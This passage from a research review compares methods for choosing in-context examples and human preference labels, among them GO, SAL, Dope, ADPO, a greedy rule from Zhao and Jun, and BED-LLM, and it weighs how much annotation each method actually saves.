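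GO's performance also depends on how the vectors represent the data. When the group replaced the raw numbers in the tabular tasks with Instructor embeddings of the same numbers treated as text, GO always did worse. Their explanation is that the original features reflect similarity between rows better than the embeddings do. Text has no such original features, so GO's choices are limited by how well the embeddings capture which texts are alike.

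### Selected and random examples in newer models

Newer models can read far longer prompts than the three models tested here, and the choice of examples matters little when a prompt contains enough of them. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, from May 2024, found that retrieving relevant examples for each question far outperforms random choice in short prompts, but that the advantage shrinks as examples are added.

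The broadest comparison, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), tested four selection methods against random choice on 18 datasets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1, with 64 examples in the prompt. Selection was significantly better in only 18 of 216 tests, when chance alone would produce between 5 and 11. The study suggests this is because 64 examples, however chosen, already cover most of the range of a typical dataset.

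Two studies from 2025 give more support to selecting examples. In *Refract ICL*, adding more examples without choosing them carefully could make results worse, even with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Pfister and colleagues combined a few examples similar to the question with a much larger random set. On Gemini Pro and Flash, this consistently beat using only random examples.

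However, someone with only five labelled examples can't fill a long prompt, and selection does seem to matter when examples are few. In the comparison with Gemini and Llama, choosing examples by similarity worked particularly well when the prompt held few of them. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports the same for detecting illicit promotions with a Mistral model, where similar examples beat random ones at almost every prompt size.

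In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) measured how much a single example affects accuracy. They took about 1,000 candidates from each of four datasets, put each one alone in the prompt and measured accuracy on the whole test set, mainly with models of three billion parameters. Accuracy varied widely, and some examples made the model less accurate than it was with no example. The researchers had hoped to predict the good examples from the model's internal activations, but no measure they tried had a correlation with accuracy greater than 0.33 in absolute value.

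Most of these studies draw on examples that already have labels, and many choose a new set for every question. GO has a harder task because it must choose one set for all the test examples before anyone has labelled it. Successful retrieval therefore shows that good examples exist, but not that GO can find them. Having the model write more examples is also a cheaper way to supplement a few labelled ones. In the Gemini experiments, synthetic examples filtered for quality improved performance by 5%.

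*The Power of Adaptation* (2024) tests whether it helps to pick examples one at a time, as GO and SAL do, but uses entropy instead of variance. Its method updates its estimates of uncertainty as examples are added to the prompt, whereas Active-Prompt chooses them all at once. The average gain with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini was under one percentage point. The two approaches performed about equally when the prompt held only a few examples, so picking them one at a time may add little to prompts as short as those in the May version, which held five.

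Stronger models may gain less from carefully chosen examples. Zhang and colleagues found an average improvement of 5.8% with GPT-2 on tasks their policy was not trained on. The improvement was small with the smallest GPT-3 model and even smaller with larger ones. These results are old, but researchers still study prompt examples on recent models. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026), for instance, includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

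No independent test of GO or SAL seems to have appeared, on these models or older ones. The closest later work is *When, Where, How* (2026), which studies labeling on a limited budget when the target inputs are known in advance. It compares rules that select examples for those targets with rules based on diversity or uncertainty. However, its models are built for tabular data, so its results can't establish whether the chosen examples make language models more accurate.

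## Does the method make human supervision cheaper?

Nobody seems to have measured whether GO or SAL saves human labour. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a few informative and varied examples can replace many, so an expert would have fewer answers to write. But they used no annotators, and they measured error after a fixed number of labels, five in the May version. To show a saving, a study would have to set a target error and count the labels each method needs to reach it. The tables don't show whether random choice would need closer to six labels to match GO's five, a saving of one, or closer to 50, a saving of 45.

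The saving also depends on how many test examples share a prompt, which is 20 in the May version. Someone who can label five training examples can usually label the 20 test examples too, without a language model. GO therefore saves at most 15 labels per batch, and the user has to accept some errors in return. On film genres, GO's error ranged from 0.02 with Vicuna to 0.38 with Falcon (about eight wrong answers in 20). With a single test example, as in the April version's basic setting, labelling five other examples takes more work than labelling the test example itself. That is worth doing only if the labeller can't label the test example, for instance because it is private.

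Labeling examples for a prompt is much more worthwhile if the prompt will be reused on thousands of similar inputs. But then the difference between five labels and 15 hardly matters, unless each one requires an expensive specialist. A large and varied set of inputs also resembles the two-class setting, where GO performed only slightly better than a design that ignored the test examples.

GO also involves less waiting than SAL. The group set the budget at five examples to imitate a user who needs answers quickly. GO can send all five to annotators at once, while SAL has to wait for each label before choosing the next example. If a specialist handles requests once a day, GO's prompt is ready after one day and SAL's after five.

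Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct biased or discriminatory output and does not stop a language model from producing plausible falsehoods. Someone still has to check the model's answers, and the label budget does not cover that work.

### Choosing which answers people compare

The economic case is stronger for preference labels, in which a person judges which of several model answers is best. Developers commonly use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Developers need many more than five labels, and one set can influence every answer the finished model gives.

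In his abstract for a talk in Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, Kveton gives the cost of high-quality human feedback as the motivation for this work. He describes approximating either the reward model or the language model with a linear model, then applying optimal design.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, a NeurIPS paper from 2024, did this for reward models. The authors are the six people behind the prompt paper and Kousha Kalantari. What their algorithm chooses is a list: a question together with $K$ candidate answers. Answer $k$ to question $i$ has a feature vector $x_{i,k}$ and a reward $x_{i,k}^\top\theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is unknown. They study two kinds of feedback:

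- With absolute feedback, a person gives every answer in the list a noisy score.
- With ranking feedback, a person puts the answers in order, and better answers tend to come earlier. If there are two answers and their rewards differ by $\Delta$, the better one wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

Each list enters the design as a matrix $A_i$. For absolute feedback, its columns are the feature vectors of the answers. For ranking feedback, they are the differences between pairs of answers, because a ranking reveals only how the answers compare. If $\pi(i)$ is the share of queries that go to list $i$, the information matrix is $V_\pi = \sum_i \pi(i) A_i A_i^\top$, and the quantity to minimise is

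$$\max_i \operatorname{tr}\big(A_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} A_i\big).$$

The trace adds up the prediction variances within a list, and the maximum selects the list with the largest total. The group generalised the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from vectors to matrices, and all its conclusions still hold, so maximising the determinant of $V_\pi$ again gives the best design. The theorem applies here, unlike in the prompt problem, because people judge the same lists that the model has to rank.

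The algorithm, Dope (for "D-optimal preference elicitation"), computes this design and draws $n$ lists from it. It then collects the feedback, estimates $\theta_*$ and sorts the answers in every list by estimated reward. Like GO, it can send out all its queries at once. The group also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit with two answers per question.

An example from the paper shows how random choice can go wrong. Only one of 2,000 questions has an answer that reveals anything about a certain feature, and 500 random draws, with repeats allowed, would miss that question 78% of the time. The optimal design gives it half of all the queries. This is sensible if each query produces an independent judgement, as the theory assumes, but one person asked the same question 250 times would mostly repeat their answer.

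Unlike the prompt paper, this one measures savings in labels. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded the number of wrongly ordered answer pairs per question, averaged over 100 runs. The table shows how many queries Dope needed to match its closest rival's lowest loss in the three experiments with ranking feedback.

| Data | Questions | Answers per question | Closest rival's queries | Dope's queries for the same loss |
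|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

The 70% saving on the two real datasets, which would be worth a lot of money, was measured with simulated feedback. The group fitted a linear reward model to the rankings in each dataset and used it to generate the annotators' answers, so the simulated annotators behaved exactly as Dope assumes people do. The rewards depended on only 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic, randomly projected from embeddings of 768 numbers. So Dope saves 70% if the linear model is true. The group lists training and evaluating a reward model inside a language model as future work.

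The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of cost, because ranking five answers takes a person longer than comparing two. On Nectar, Dope's closest rival was APO, which selects pairs. Random choice is a fairer comparison because, like Dope, it selects whole lists. It did worse than APO, so Dope's saving over random choice was at least as large as its saving over APO.

### Training the language model on preferences directly

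Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, made this problem linear by assuming that only the network's last layer learns. The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then proportional to $\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta)$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed.

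Under that assumption DPO becomes a form of logistic regression, and the information matrix for a set $S$ of labelled pairs is

$$\beta^2 \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, $p_i$ is the estimated probability that a person prefers the first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the estimate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%. Unlike in GO and Dope, labels can change which pair is worth asking about next, because they change these estimates.

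The paper has two algorithms. ADPO repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of this matrix, collects a person's label for it and updates its estimates. In the experiments it re-estimated $\theta$ only when the number of labels reached a power of two. Between updates it doesn't need the new labels, so someone could collect 4,096 of them in about a dozen batches. ADPO+ is for data that people have already labelled. It uses all the labels to estimate $\theta$ and then selects a subset for training, which saves computing but no annotation.

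The main theorem bounds the largest error in the model's log-odds that one answer beats another. For both algorithms, the bound shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. In the language-model experiments, $d$ was 4,096. With 4,096 labels, $d/\sqrt{n}$ is 64, but the theorem's assumptions already limit the error to 2 when $\beta = 1$, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. The theorem also assumes that the data stay diverse enough as the algorithm uses up the best pairs, and Kveton and colleagues have no upper bound on the constant that measures this.

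The first experiments turned two image-classification datasets into simulated preferences. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labelled pairs to match random choice with 32,768. However, ADPO+ had access to all 65,536 labels before choosing its pairs, so this result does not show that fewer labels need to be collected. ADPO, which chose without access to the labels, ranked second on the largest error and beat every baseline on all measures at large sample sizes.

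The results with language models are weaker. The group fine-tuned Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on subsets of a pool of 5,000 Nectar prompts. ADPO+ was clearly best on two measures of how confidently the model separates good answers from bad. At larger sample sizes, ADPO was only among the best three of the five methods. The trend was least clear for accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Kveton and colleagues think this is because many answers were about equally good. Another possible reason is that the sample sizes marked on the plots are 2,048 and 4,096, and a random sample of 4,096 contains most of the pool.

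### An objection to optimal design for preferences

Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that G- and D-optimal criteria don't suit this problem at all. These criteria narrow the confidence interval around each reward difference, wherever that interval lies. But to tell which of two answers people prefer, you only need to know whether the difference is positive or negative.

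Suppose that the interval for one pair of answers runs from 0.5 to 2.5, and for another from −0.1 to 0.5. A rule based on width asks about the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy algorithm asks about the second. It scores each pair by

$$D_t(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta_t|,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features, $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $z^\top\hat\theta_t$ is its centre. The scores are −0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

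They also construct a case in which the difference is large. It has $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a clear winner except one, whose margin is a small $\epsilon$. A width-based rule spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a margin of 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

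A second algorithm computes a full design in which each pair's uncertainty is divided by its margin. Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in its label count is within a constant of the best possible, though the constant grows with the largest reward difference. The guarantee relies on a confidence bound that requires data chosen independently of earlier answers, so the algorithm must repeat all its main-phase queries at the end.

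Their main test uses recorded preferences from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which is more realistic than feedback simulated from a fitted model. They trained a linear reward model on embeddings from Gemma 2, adding labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than five other methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pair with the closest predicted rewards, started slowly and nearly caught up.

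The objection applies fully to Dope, which fixes its design before anyone gives feedback. It applies less to ADPO, because the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives more weight to close pairs. Zhao and Jun cite Kveton's DPO paper for their D-optimal baseline and say that the baseline uses no label information, but their formula for it includes the current estimate $\hat\theta_t$, which depends on the labels.

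It is also unclear how useful the extra labels are. Counting correct signs gives a pair of almost equally good answers the same importance as a pair with one terrible answer, even though ranking the close pair wrongly does little harm and people's judgements are noisiest on such pairs. Zhao and Jun's other test is closer to what a developer cares about. The reward models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule again did best on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

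Zhao and Jun have good reason to say that width alone is the wrong target once labels are plentiful. When labels are few, D-optimal design remains a reasonable start, and the greedy rule still includes the width term. Their reasoning also applies to GO when the answers are classes. GO will use a label to reduce uncertainty about the most uncertain test example even if the model would have classified it correctly without that label. Because GO doesn't use the answers, it can't detect when this happens.

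### Asking the user instead

The April version of the prompt paper opens with a different kind of human input, a user's answers to a medical chatbot's questions. The user first reports fatigue, a cough and shortness of breath. The chatbot then asks about symptoms that would point to a particular condition, such as chest pain, leg swelling or an irregular pulse, and the user marks each as present or absent.

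GO and SAL would choose other patients' cases for someone to diagnose, and put those in the prompt. An answer about chest pain instead adds information about the case being diagnosed. GO and SAL don't really do this, and neither version of the paper tests it.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built something much closer to that chatbot, and Choudhury and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026. Their system picks each question $x$ by its expected information gain about an unknown $\theta$, such as the user's condition or taste in films:

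$$\text{gain}(x) = H[p(y; x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y \mid \theta; x)].$$

$H$ is entropy and $y$ is the answer. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. The second is high when the answer would still be hard to predict if you knew $\theta$, so subtracting it gives low scores to questions whose answers are unpredictable but reveal little about $\theta$. In the paper's example, the system tries to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. A question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, but scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01.

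In each round, the language model proposes possible values of $\theta$, and the system discards those that conflict with earlier answers. The model then suggests multiple-choice questions, and the system asks the one with the highest gain. In games of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 45% to 93% for animals and from 34% to 64% for everyday things. In a second test, the system asked five questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten. Its recommendations earned higher ratings than those of the baselines, but the margin was smaller than in 20 Questions.

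When Choudhury and colleagues removed the step that discards conflicting guesses, and relied on the model to take account of earlier answers in its prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. Models often made guesses that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. This result in the paper is a warning for SAL, which relies on the same ability. SAL judges a candidate by how much more certain the model's answers become once the candidate is in the prompt, so it will score premature certainty as a success.

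No people took part in these tests either. Language models played the users and rated the films. In Adobe Research's *Our evolving relationship with artificial intelligence*, an August 2025 interview, Kveton describes a long-standing interest in algorithms that learn step by step from interactions with people. For years those interactions were mostly clicks, which Kveton calls "a very limited form of interaction", and conversation with a language model is much richer. But user studies are extremely slow, so Kveton proposes to replace or supplement them with simulated people. One language model would play a shop's sales assistant and another the customer, and the assistant would learn from their conversations. This would reduce the need for human feedback far more than a careful choice of questions could, provided that the simulated customers behave like real ones, which only studies of real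 customers can establish.
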